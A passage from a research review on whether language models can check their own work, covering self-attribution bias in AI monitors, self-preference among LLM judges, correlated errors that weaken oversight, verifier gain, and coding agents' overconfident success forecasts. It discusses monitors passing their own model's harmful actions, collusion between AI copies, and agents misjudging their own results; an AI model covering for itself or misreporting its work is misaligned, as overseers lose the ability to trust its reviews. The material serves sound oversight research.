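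This rules out some explanations based on wording. If the new-context prompt only sounded harsher than a follow-up question, another model's patch should have gained just as much from the change of format. It also counts against the simplest form of the commitment explanation of snowballing. If a model only stayed consistent with the text in its reply, it should favour any patch there, whoever wrote it. Khullar and colleagues suggest that the models recognise their own work in some way, but don't identify how.

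The selection problem could also explain this. A model lacks the knowledge to recognise some of its own mistakes, so its ratings of them might be less certain and easier to shift. However, the monitor distinguished its own working patches from its faulty ones almost perfectly in a new context, so at least in that case it had the knowledge it needed.

Developers usually test a monitor by collecting a fixed set of good and bad actions, often from several sources, and measuring how well the monitor separates them. In the code correctness task, a developer using this method would have measured 0.99 for the same-turn format and concluded that it was safe to use. In operation, with the monitor rating patches it had just written, the figure would have been 0.89. The developer would also have chosen the approval threshold from the wrong set of ratings. Khullar and colleagues therefore advise against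 relying mainly on fixed examples to test monitors of this kind.

A follow-up question is tempting because it is simple and lets the software reuse the computation already done on the conversation. Some research on *confessions*, in which a model reports on its own misconduct after finishing a task, uses this format. Khullar and colleagues consider the problem fairly easy to avoid by copying the transcript and the action into a new context, as in fresh-session review.

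The off-policy effect is not always weak. Ratings shifted noticeably in the 200 phishing and pop-up scenarios, all of which were off-policy. For essays about ethical dilemmas, also off-policy, the direction of the shift is unclear. According to the paper's text, models became lenient more often than strict. But an appendix ranks ten models by average shift, with positive numbers meaning more bias, and seven have negative averages, down to −2.42 for Gemma 3 27B. If the numbers are really changes in the harmfulness rating, the ranking is labeled backwards and agrees with the text.

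Tsui's results may still fit this pattern, because Tsui never asked the models to check anything. The errors in Self-Correction Bench were all off-policy and still produced a large gap, but a model might leave anyone's error uncorrected in its own reply if nothing prompts it to look, and yet judge another model's error fairly when asked. *The Self-Correction Illusion* complicates this account, because its models often failed to name a planted error even when asked to audit, though naming a wrong line is harder than giving a number.

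### Longer reasoning and short conversations

Khullar and colleagues varied how many tokens Claude Sonnet 4 could use for hidden reasoning in the code risk task and found no consistent effect on the bias. The bias was sometimes weaker with longer reasoning, which they suggest may be because the software removes the hidden reasoning before the rating, so the conversation no longer matches what the model wrote. Tsui found only small blind spots in reasoning models, but models that tend to correct planted mistakes while working can evidently still be biased when they rate their finished work.

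The study used simple tasks and short conversations. A real coding agent may work for hundreds of turns, and its software may summarise the earlier ones to save space. The study doesn't show whether the bias grows as the agent puts in more work, or fades once a summary replaces the original text. It also included few cases in which a model took an extremely harmful action on its own. The same-turn tests may understate the effect, because some of the patches came from runs in which the model was not also asked for a rating.

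Khullar and colleagues connect their results to *collusion*, the concern that an AI system might deliberately cover for another copy of itself. They think it very unlikely that their models planned to do this. A monitor's leniency toward its own model's actions is therefore not good evidence of such a plan, but it would still let harmful actions through.

### Self-preference

*Self-preference* is a model's tendency to favour its own output when it chooses among or scores several. Tests for self-preference compare different texts, while tests for self-attribution bias show the model the same text in different formats. A model could have either bias without the other.

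Much of the discussion goes back to *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), which defined self-preference as a model scoring its own text above texts that human readers consider equally good. GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own texts from those of other models and people better than chance. When the researchers fine-tuned models to become better or worse at recognising their own texts, self-preference changed roughly in proportion. They took this as a sign that models favour their own texts because they recognise them.

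A model's preference for its own work can also be justified. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using maths, factual and programming questions with checkable answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. The researchers called a model's preference for its own answer *legitimate* if that answer was right and the other wrong, and *harmful* if its own answer was wrong and the other right.

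Models that answered more questions correctly were better judges and also preferred their own answers more often. On maths problems where only one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was seldom the wrong one, so about 97% of its votes for itself were correct. But when its answer was wrong, it still preferred that answer 86% of the time. Writing out reasoning before the verdict made models less likely to prefer their own wrong answers, especially models trained for long reasoning.

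The 86% doesn't have to be favouritism. A model that has misunderstood a problem will tend to find the same wrong answer convincing whoever gives it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, introduced a control for this. For each question that a judge had got wrong, they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how likely the judge was to vote for that instead:

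surplus = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer).

In the rerun of the maths test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54% and other models' wrong answers about 34%, a surplus of 20 points. This estimate is based on only 20 problems. Across all the repeated experiments, the average surplus was about a tenth of the self-preference measured without the control, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On the two sets of news summaries from the 2024 study, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had a surplus of around −20 points, meaning they favoured other models' inferior summaries more than their own inferior ones.

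Some self-preference remained. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, the surplus was 23 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 19 for Qwen2.5-72B. Asking models to reason before giving a verdict helped in some cases, but Qwen models tended to become more biased, so the improvement Chen and colleagues found may not be reliable.

Chae and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their story elements. Without labels, seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average, and the gap was largest for Kimi K2.6. But nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the judges' average preference for their own selections fell to 0.003 points.

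Code may be an exception. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models judge whether programs passed particular tests, then counted how often each judge said "passed" when the program had failed. GPT-5 made this mistake 20 times as often for its own programs as for those of unrelated models. The ratio is so high partly because GPT-5, whose verdicts were 97% correct overall, seldom made the mistake for other models. GPT-5's remaining bugs may also have been harder to see than other models' bugs. Pombal and colleagues state that the bias persists when they control for difficulty, but the 20-fold figure comes from comparing different failures.

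On the LessWrong post, Khullar and colleagues reported that models rating patches in a new context hardly favoured their own over other models'. The large bias in their study therefore seems to occur only when the model wrote the text and the text appears in the assistant's turn. In the test by Pombal and colleagues, the programs were not in the judge's turn, so if GPT-5's leniency there is real, starting a new conversation will not remove all of it.

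### Accepting a correction to one's own draft

Reviewing work often means deciding whether to accept someone's correction. If models defend their own writing, they should reject valid corrections to it more often than valid corrections to other writing. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this with IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word.

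Each model wrote drafts, and the program picked out those that broke an instruction. The researchers then generated small edits and kept one per draft that the program confirmed would fix the problem without breaking anything else. In the author condition, the model saw the edit in the conversation where it had written the draft and decided whether to accept it. In the fresh condition, a different model made the decision in a new conversation. Neither learned that a program had checked the edit. The measure is

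G = (share of edits the author rejects) − (share the fresh model rejects),

so a defensive author would have a positive G.

| Author | Drafts | Author rejects | Fresh model rejects | G, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% | +4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% | +1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% | −14.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% | −28.2 |
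| All | 85 | 15.3% | 20.4% | −5.1 |

Overall, the models that wrote the drafts rejected slightly fewer valid edits than the fresh models did, with a 95% confidence interval for G from −12.9 to +2.7 points. A smaller trial with 27 drafts found no difference. When the models that wrote the drafts rejected an edit, they almost always cited a specific fault, such as a required name spoiling a limerick's rhyme. Only one of the 39 rejections stated a plain preference for the original.

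Guey and Bougault point out a flaw in their comparison. The fresh decision always came from a different model, and models differ in how strict they are. The authoring models' rejection rates were all close to 15%, while those of the fresh models ranged from 9% to 44%, so G mostly reflects which models served as the comparison. A strict comparison model could hide an authoring model's tendency to defend its own work. Khullar and colleagues avoided this problem by having the same model judge in both formats.

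The researchers tested only mid-tier models, because stronger ones break too few of these instructions, and they say their sample is too small to exclude effects below about 13 points. Every suggested edit was also good, so a model that accepted all of them would have scored perfectly. Pombal and colleagues used the same benchmark and also found little self-preference, with a statistically significant effect for only two of their twelve judges. Simple instructions with a clear right answer may leave little room for bias.

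Even a perfect version of this experiment could find no defensiveness in a model with strong self-attribution bias. A model that rates its own patch must find the fault itself, but here the user points to a specific change and asks whether to make it. That edit already contains the information a lenient self-review would miss, and the relabelling experiments found that models respond readily to what a user shows them.

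## Thirty-seven models checking their own and each other's solutions

Guey and Bougault could not separate defensiveness from strictness, because a different model always made the fresh decision. If every model checks every model's work, researchers can compare how a model treats its own mistakes with how it treats those of others. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) does this using natural errors from nine sets of problems.

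### Models, problems and pairings

The 37 models are all open-weight and have between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Sixteen are *base models*, which have only learned to continue text. The other 21 also had *post-training*, which teaches a model to answer questions or to reason. They include four Llama 3 models, seven Qwen2.5 models, six Qwen3 models and four models from DeepSeek. Most of the results concern these 21, and the base models are there mainly to show what post-training changes.

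| Benchmark | Problems | Content |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | School maths |
| AIME | 963 | Competition maths, 1983 to 2025 |
| CommonSenseQA | 2,442 | Everyday knowledge |
| MMLU (STEM) | 316 | Exam questions in science and technology |
| MMLU (social sciences) | 308 | Exam questions in social science |
| GPQA | 198 | Graduate-level science |
| 3SAT | 1,000 | Finding true/false values that satisfy a logical formula |
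| Sudoku | 1,000 | 9 × 9 grids with 12 empty cells |
| Matrix multiplication | 1,000 | Products of two 4 × 4 matrices |

The prompt described the verifier as a teacher evaluating a student's answer. The verifier reasoned step by step, then judged the answer correct or incorrect. The prompt was the same when the verifier had written the answer itself, so differences in role labels or stated authorship could not affect the verdict.

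Lu and colleagues sorted the results by three types of pairing. In self-verification, a model checks its own solutions. In intra-family verification, it checks the solutions of other models in its family, as when the largest Qwen3 model checks the smallest. In cross-family verification, it checks solutions from another family's models. With 21 models, there are 21 self-verification pairs, 96 intra-family pairs and 324 cross-family pairs.

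The four DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model R1, but a Qwen model checking one of them still counts as cross-family verification. The benefit of using an unrelated verifier could therefore be larger than the study shows.

### Verifier gain

Developers can use a verifier as a filter, having the solver try again until the verifier accepts a solution. This is rejection sampling. *Verifier gain* is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, minus the solver's accuracy without a filter. Let *p* be the solver's accuracy, *h* the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and *m* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

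verifier gain = *p* × *h* ÷ (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *m*) − *p*.

Here *m* is the miss rate, which Lu and colleagues call the false positive rate, and 1 − *h* is the false alarm rate, which they call the false negative rate.

In an invented example, a solver gets 60 of 100 answers right, and the verifier accepts 54 of those 60. If it also accepts 30% of the wrong answers, it accepts 66 in total, of which 54, or 82%, are right. That is about 22 points above the solver's 60%. If it accepts 70% of the wrong answers, 54 of 82 are right, and the gain is only about 6 points. A verifier that accepted wrong answers at the same rate as right ones would gain nothing.

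Verifier gain doesn't account for how many attempts the solver needs. A verifier that accepts 9% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones has the same gain of 22 points as one that accepts 90% and 30%, but the solver would need about 15 attempts per question on average instead of 1.5. The solver's error rate also limits the gain. With a solver that is right 95% of the time, either verifier gains only 3 points.

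The formula pools all the questions in a benchmark, which can overstate the benefit of trying again. Suppose the solver has a 90% chance of a right answer on half of the questions and a 10% chance on the rest. With the same verifier, the formula gives a gain of 25 points. Calculating each half separately gives a gain of only 11 points, because most new attempts at the hard questions are wrong too, and the verifier eventually accepts one. If the solver always failed on the hard half, the formula would give 26 points, but trying again would gain only about 3, all on the easy half. Since models tend to repeat certain mistakes, as Tan and colleagues found, verifier gain better describes a system that can leave a question unanswered when the verifier rejects the solution.

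Lu and colleagues tested the measure by running rejection sampling with 12 of the smaller models, allowing up to nine attempts per problem. The results were noisy where gains were small, but the overall trends matched the formula, including the smaller gains from self-verification.

### Strong solvers as verifiers of their own work

Self-verification gave the smallest gains and cross-family verification the largest. Models that solved more problems were more accurate verifiers, but they accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves and their own family, and a slightly smaller share of those from other families. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models gained something from checking their own answers, while the stronger Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing.

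A verifier can have high accuracy but low gain when the solver makes few mistakes. A verifier that approved every answer from a solver with 95% accuracy would also be 95% accurate, but its gain would be zero.

Post-training had a similar effect. It raised problem-solving accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. In both families, it also raised the miss rate and lowered the gain in self-verification, but it made the models more useful for verifying solutions from other families.

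Part of this pattern would appear even if authorship made no difference. In self-verification, a stronger verifier is also a stronger solver, so its solutions leave less room for improvement and its mistakes are harder to spot. In cross-family verification, the results average over many solvers, most of which are weaker than the strongest verifiers. *Mind the Gap*, an earlier study by Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), found that with the verifier held fixed, the improvement from filtering shrank as the solver became more capable.

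Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Verification Mirage*, using questions about medical images. Six open-weight models each judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh session and without knowing which model had written them. The statistical analysis allowed for how lenient each verifier was in general and how convincing each model's mistakes were to all the verifiers. All six still accepted their own mistakes more often, with odds of acceptance between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high as for other models' mistakes. At those odds, a verifier that accepted half of comparable mistakes by other models would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

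Because this comparison includes only wrong answers, the verifiers may have been readier to accept anything they had written, right or wrong. *PROVE* (2026), also on medical images, reports AUROC, which takes right answers into account too. Each of its four models scored lowest when verifying its own answers. Over all the answers, AUROC was 0.726 for self-verification and 0.821 for verification by another model, GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 was the best verifier tested, so its greater skill probably accounts for part of the difference. It reached 0.801 on its own answers, while the other models reached about 0.64 on theirs.

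Similarly, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that choosing between DeepSeek-V3.2's candidate answers by agreement among models from other families worked better than asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to judge them, on all seven benchmarks. The paper concludes that a model cannot judge between its own candidates. But the comparison also switched from one model to several, and from judging answers to counting matching ones, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from using other families.

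### Models that have already checked themselves

Lu and colleagues offer another explanation for the low gains for Qwen3 and DeepSeek. These models may already check their work while solving a problem, which would leave fewer errors to find in a second check. To measure this checking, they searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me verify", "wait" and "I missed".

A word search is a crude test, since "wait" could also appear in a problem about waiting times, and long solutions contain more phrases of every kind. Even when the phrases do show that a model began to check, it may not have found an error. Tsui's results suggest, though, that reasoning models that write such words do correct many planted errors.

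Checking before answering could explain the low gains from self-verification without any bias towards one's own work. A model that corrects mistakes before answering would tend to leave the ones it is worse at spotting, so it would accept a larger share of them when verifying, as Qwen3 and DeepSeek did. One test would be to have Qwen3 solve the problems with its reasoning switched off, then verify its solutions with reasoning on. If earlier checking explains the low gains, self-verification should become more useful.

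Lu and colleagues also suggest that post-training concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers, so new attempts mostly repeat the old one. That would limit how much rejection sampling can help in practice. But it cannot directly lower verifier gain, because the formula uses only the solver's accuracy and the verifier's verdicts, not how much the answers to one question vary.

### Similar solutions and shared misconceptions

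Lu and colleagues next tested whether verifiers are more lenient towards solutions that resemble their own. For the same 12 smaller models, they used a separate program to turn each solution into a list of numbers representing its content, then compared the lists to measure how similar the solver's and verifier's solutions were. The miss rate rose with similarity both among the 24 pairs within families and among the 108 across families. The gain fell with similarity across families, but the gains within families were too small to show a clear trend.

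Similarity in this sense partly reflects ability. Two accurate models will often write similar solutions because both are right, and an accurate solver leaves the verifier less to improve. A second measure reduces this problem by taking the probability each verifier assigned to a solution's text and subtracting the average over all verifiers for that solver. This largely compares different verifiers on the same solver's work. The miss rate again rose with similarity, with a slope of 0.459 across families and 0.238 within them. The gain from verification fell with similarity across families (−0.183) but rose very slightly within them (+0.043), so the evidence that similarity reduces the gain comes from pairs in different families.

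Lu and colleagues compare the effect to people's tendency to rate themselves too favourably. A model could also approve a similar solution because it shares the misconception that led to the error. It would accept that mistake from any solver, but would encounter it most often in its own work and in that of solvers with the same gaps in knowledge. Self-preference, or a preference for a familiar style, would produce the same pattern in the miss rate.

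Jin and colleagues found evidence for shared misconceptions. When a model answered a question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, the new answer repeated the mistake or was compatible with it in 79% of cases. A preference for its own text could not have caused this, since the model did not see that text. Some repeats would occur by chance on questions with few possible answers. Still, a verifier that solves the problem again would approve most of these mistakes.

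For such a verifier, the miss rate is the product of two probabilities:

miss rate = P(verifier gets the question wrong, given that the solver did) × P(their wrong answers match).

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. As a hypothetical example, suppose a verifier also got half of the solver's missed questions wrong. At a 60% match rate, it would reach the same wrong answer on 30% of those questions and miss the solver's error. If it got 80% of them wrong, it would miss 48% of the errors.

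Kim and colleagues also simulated judges that marked other models' answers by comparing them with their own. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because they counted shared mistakes as correct. They underrated models more accurate than themselves because they marked right answers wrong whenever their own answer was wrong. These errors can occur even if the judge doesn't recognise or prefer any model's work.

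Comparing models' agreement with random choice can overstate what they have in common. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so independently trained models might choose the same one, just as students do. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, which the paper attributes partly to attractive wrong options. Errors in the answer key would also look like shared mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), which tested a different set of 37 models, identified 160 questions that all of them got wrong. On one of these, all 37 chose the same option out of ten, which either a faulty key or a shared misconception could explain.

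A verifier approves a shared mistake whether it comes from a tempting option or a common training history. Shared mistakes also make using more models less helpful than one might expect. On 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian test, at least one of 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

### Whether shared errors grow with capability

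More accurate models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimated how much several features of a pair of models raise the rate at which their wrong answers match. On HELM, the rate was about 13.5 percentage points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, and 2.2 points higher when they came from the same company. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, accuracy added about 5 points, a shared company 6.6 and a shared architecture 7.6. Choosing a verifier from another company therefore removes only part of the overlap.

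Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models agree often just because both are right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and would choose the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3% by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is 0.28. A value of 0 means no more agreement than independent models would show, and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure, called CAPA, uses the probability that each model gives to every option instead of only its final choice.

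Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models were more similar to each other. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so the difficulty of the questions that more accurate models still get wrong doesn't seem to explain the trend. The researchers don't know the cause, but the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

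They also had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B had scored 51%. The researchers acknowledge that this is a correlation, and no one has yet made a model less similar to others without also changing its abilities.

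More recent work suggests that the overlap persists among leading models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured whether pairs of judges made mistakes on the same comparisons between answers. The average correlation was 0.42 for leading models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one. A weaker judge may therefore add more independent information than a second leading model, although it also makes more mistakes.

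Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a whole group fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models all failed on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations had predicted 0.1%. On a harder benchmark, all 15 failed on 6 of 200 questions, or 3%, against a prediction of 0.5%. With so few questions, a few errors in the answer key would noticeably change the results.

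These results limit how far Lu and colleagues' findings generalize. Their strongest models were the most useful verifiers of other families' solutions, but only on average, across many weak solvers. When one leading model checks another, the verifier is more capable but also more likely to make the same errors as the solver. No verifier in their study had more than 72 billion parameters, so the advantage of checking across families could be smaller between today's largest models.

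### The generation-verification gap

Song and colleagues give a precise form to the old idea that checking is easier than solving. The *generation-verification gap* is the accuracy of a solver's answers after a verifier has filtered them, minus their accuracy before:

gap(solver, verifier) = accuracy after filtering − accuracy before filtering.

This resembles verifier gain, but Song and colleagues define the filtering separately for each question. A question that the solver always gets wrong therefore adds nothing to the gap, however often the verifier rejects the solver's answers. When model A checks its own solutions, the gap is written gap(A, A).

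The study tested only base models and drew 128 answers to each question. On trivia questions, checking their own answers raised the accuracy of Qwen2 models of four sizes by less than one percentage point, although the largest answered 41% correctly. A model that doesn't know a fact has little to check the answer against. On 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, the three smaller models gained nothing, while the largest rose from 8.8% to about 26% correct when its answers were filtered by its own checks. A finished grid is easy to check in principle, but a model still needs enough skill to do it.

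Song and colleagues also found that larger models gained more from self-verification in maths, which seems to conflict with the result for Qwen3 and DeepSeek. But their measure divides the gap by the room left for improvement, so it does not fall just because a model is already accurate. They also excluded post-trained models, which had the smallest self-verification gains in Lu and colleagues' study.

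In the study by Lu and colleagues, the largest gains from verification came on GSM8K, AIME, 3SAT and Sudoku, although self-verification added little on any task. They attribute the differences to the nature of the tasks. Checking a proposed solution to a logical formula means testing each clause, while finding one may require a long search. Checking a science answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it, and checking a matrix product usually means multiplying the matrices again. However, the puzzles in the study were small. In one example, the same variable appears in all six clauses and setting it to true solves the whole formula, so a long search can't explain why that puzzle would be harder to solve than to check. AIME may also be a special case, because some models had perhaps seen similar problems in training.

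A model can be better at checking than at solving and still check its own work as well as it checks other models'. Suppose that filtering by model A raises both its own accuracy and model B's from 60% to 70%. Then gap(A, A) and gap(B, A) are both 10 points, so checking improves on A's solving, but A checks B's work no better than its own. If filtering instead left A at 60% and still raised B to 70%, A would gain nothing from checking its own work and would be better at checking B's. A Sudoku grid is equally easy to check whoever filled it in, so a difference between checking a model's own work and other models' work must come from something other than how easy the problem is to check, such as a misconception that the solver and the verifier share.

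*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models are often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same tasks, and better at accepting right answers than at rejecting wrong ones. A verifier that is less accurate than the solver can still be useful. If a solver is right 90% of the time and the verifier accepts 85% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the verifier's accuracy is 83.5%, but 96% of the answers it accepts are right.

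A model can also get better at checking its own work if the check requires something other than solving the problem again. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), the verifier may compare several attempts and investigate where they disagree, concentrate on one claim, or look up evidence that the solver never consulted. Jin and colleagues tested a version of this on their medical images. When a model's second answer disagreed with the one it had accepted, they turned the disagreement into a small question about what the image shows. The model answered that question without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule then decided whether the original answer stood. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted and 12.1% of the right ones. The method can only work when the second answer differs from the first, so it doesn't correct mistakes that a model repeats every time.

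## Predicting failure before, during and after a coding task

The experiments so far asked models to judge existing work. A developer might also want to know beforehand whether a model will fail, to avoid paying for an unsuccessful attempt. Most evidence from short questions suggests that models judge finished answers better than they predict their own errors. This is to be expected, because a finished answer may contain a visible mistake, whereas a model predicting its errors has only the question to go on. The evidence from coding tasks is mixed, and some of it suggests the opposite.

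### P(True) and P(IK)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced one measure for judging an answer and another for forecasting. The Anthropic team worked mainly with models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters trained only to continue text.

The researchers had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The probability it gave to (A), called P(True), is its estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 solved examples, it became fairly well calibrated, but the examples did little to help it distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model several of its other answers to the same question also helped on short-answer tasks. The largest model's answers were far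 more likely to be right when P(True) was above 50% than they were overall.

Judge models of every size distinguished right answers from wrong ones more easily when the answers came from smaller models. Authorship therefore cannot be the whole reason a model's own answers are hard to judge, though Kadavath and colleagues suspected that models rate their own answers as especially plausible.

P(IK) is the model's estimate, from the question alone, of its chance of knowing the answer. The researchers had to train the model to make this estimate. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and fine-tuned the model, with a small added output, to predict the share that were right. The table shows how well the largest model's forecasts separated questions it could answer from those it couldn't, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

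| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The forecasts were still somewhat useful on unfamiliar tasks, but they were often poorly calibrated. After training on trivia alone, the model mostly underestimated its chances of success on other tasks, while after training on four tasks it overestimated them on school maths, which was not one of the four. The forecasts responded sensibly to new information. When the question was which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model's estimated chance of knowing the answer rose from 18% to 78% once the prompt included an article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

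These results can't show which moment is better for an estimate, because the researchers trained models to make the forecasts but only prompted them for the judgements. That difference matters because, according to *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), the confidence models state before answering is essentially uncorrelated with their accuracy until they have been fine-tuned to predict that accuracy.

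Kale (2026) makes a more even comparison in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asking each model both before and after it answered for the probability that its answer would be correct. On maths questions, the average AUROC of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.61 before answering to 0.77 after. The five smaller open models improved only from 0.59 to 0.62, and on logic questions the two closed models' estimates were better before they answered. Kale describes the gains as generally modest, and the later estimate took more than twice as much computation.

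### Three coding agents before and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, extended P(IK) to coding agents. They call their measure P(IS), for "probability that I succeed". GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines in four files on average. A separate agent running the same model then estimated the chance of success from one of three sets of information:

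- Before the work, it saw the task description and could explore the existing code.
- During the work, it saw what the coding agent had done after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps.
- After the work, it saw the description and the finished patch, and could explore the code with the patch applied.

The estimating agents could read files but not run tests, which might have revealed the outcome. The results therefore don't apply to a reviewer that can run the code. Self-attribution bias depends on the patch being in the reviewer's own turn, but this reviewer saw the patch as a proposal by another agent, so the bias is unlikely to explain what follows.

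| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

All three models succeeded far less often than they predicted. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for solved tasks were below 30%. Success means passing the benchmark's tests, so if some tests reject acceptable patches, the models were less overconfident than they appear. But the tests would have to be very unreliable to explain gaps of 34 to 77 points.

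All three models also separated successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts. The evidence for this is weak, because none of the differences is statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for GPT runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, the intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. Kaddour and colleagues find it suggestive that all three models lean the same way, but if timing made no difference and the three results were independent, all three would still do better before the work one time in eight. Gemini's result adds little, because the model predicted success for almost every task and so barely ranked them.

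Calibration was not consistently better before or after the task. Kaddour and colleagues grouped similar estimates and measured the average gap between the stated probabilities and the actual success rates. This error rose from 0.35 before the work to 0.42 after it for GPT, fell from 0.77 to 0.66 for Gemini and barely changed for Claude. They write that seeing a proposed solution may harm calibration, but only GPT's results clearly fit this. A safer conclusion is that reading the patch didn't noticeably help these models overall.

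### Doubt during the work

The estimates made during the work show a different pattern. Each cell gives the mean estimate, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Model | After 25% of steps | After 50% | After 75% | Finished patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% (0.53) | 63% (0.51) | 47% (0.53) | 73% (0.58) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% (0.49) | 80% (0.64) | 67% (0.64) | 77% (0.51) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% (0.62) | 37% (0.52) | 17% (0.52) | 61% (0.55) |

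Kaddour and colleagues call the decline "cold feet". Claude's confidence fell on 97% of the tasks and GPT's on 71%. After three quarters of the steps, Claude's estimates were below its actual success rate of 27%, but they averaged 61% with the finished patch. One possible reason is that the record of an agent's work includes false starts and failed searches, which the finished patch leaves out.

Confidence fell by similar amounts on tasks the agents solved and tasks they failed, so the drop was of little use for spotting failures. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on the tasks it solved (46 points against 38). Gemini's discrimination between solved and failed tasks rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work, but with only 22 successes in 100 tasks, that rise could easily be chance.

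Falling confidence can lower a model's calibration error without making the model better at identifying which tasks will fail. After 75% of the steps, GPT's calibration error was 0.19, the lowest that any prompt in the study produced for that model. Its estimates had moved nearer to the true success rate, but its AUROC was close to chance.

### Anchoring on a plausible patch

Kaddour and colleagues suggest *anchoring* as the reason the finished patch didn't help. A reviewer that sees a coherent patch may judge how plausible it looks instead of how hard the task is.

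Kaddour and colleagues give an example from qutebrowser, a web browser, where the task was to let users choose a new dark-mode policy offered by the browser's underlying engine. Before the work, the forecaster estimated a 45% chance of success. It listed the biggest risk as getting the exact name of a setting wrong in Chromium, the software on which the engine is built, because it had no outside reference to check. After the work, the reviewer listed what the patch added, wrote that its logic "seems sound" and estimated an 82% chance of success. The patch failed. The reviewer couldn't check the Chromium setting any better than the forecaster could, but its quoted explanation doesn't mention that risk.

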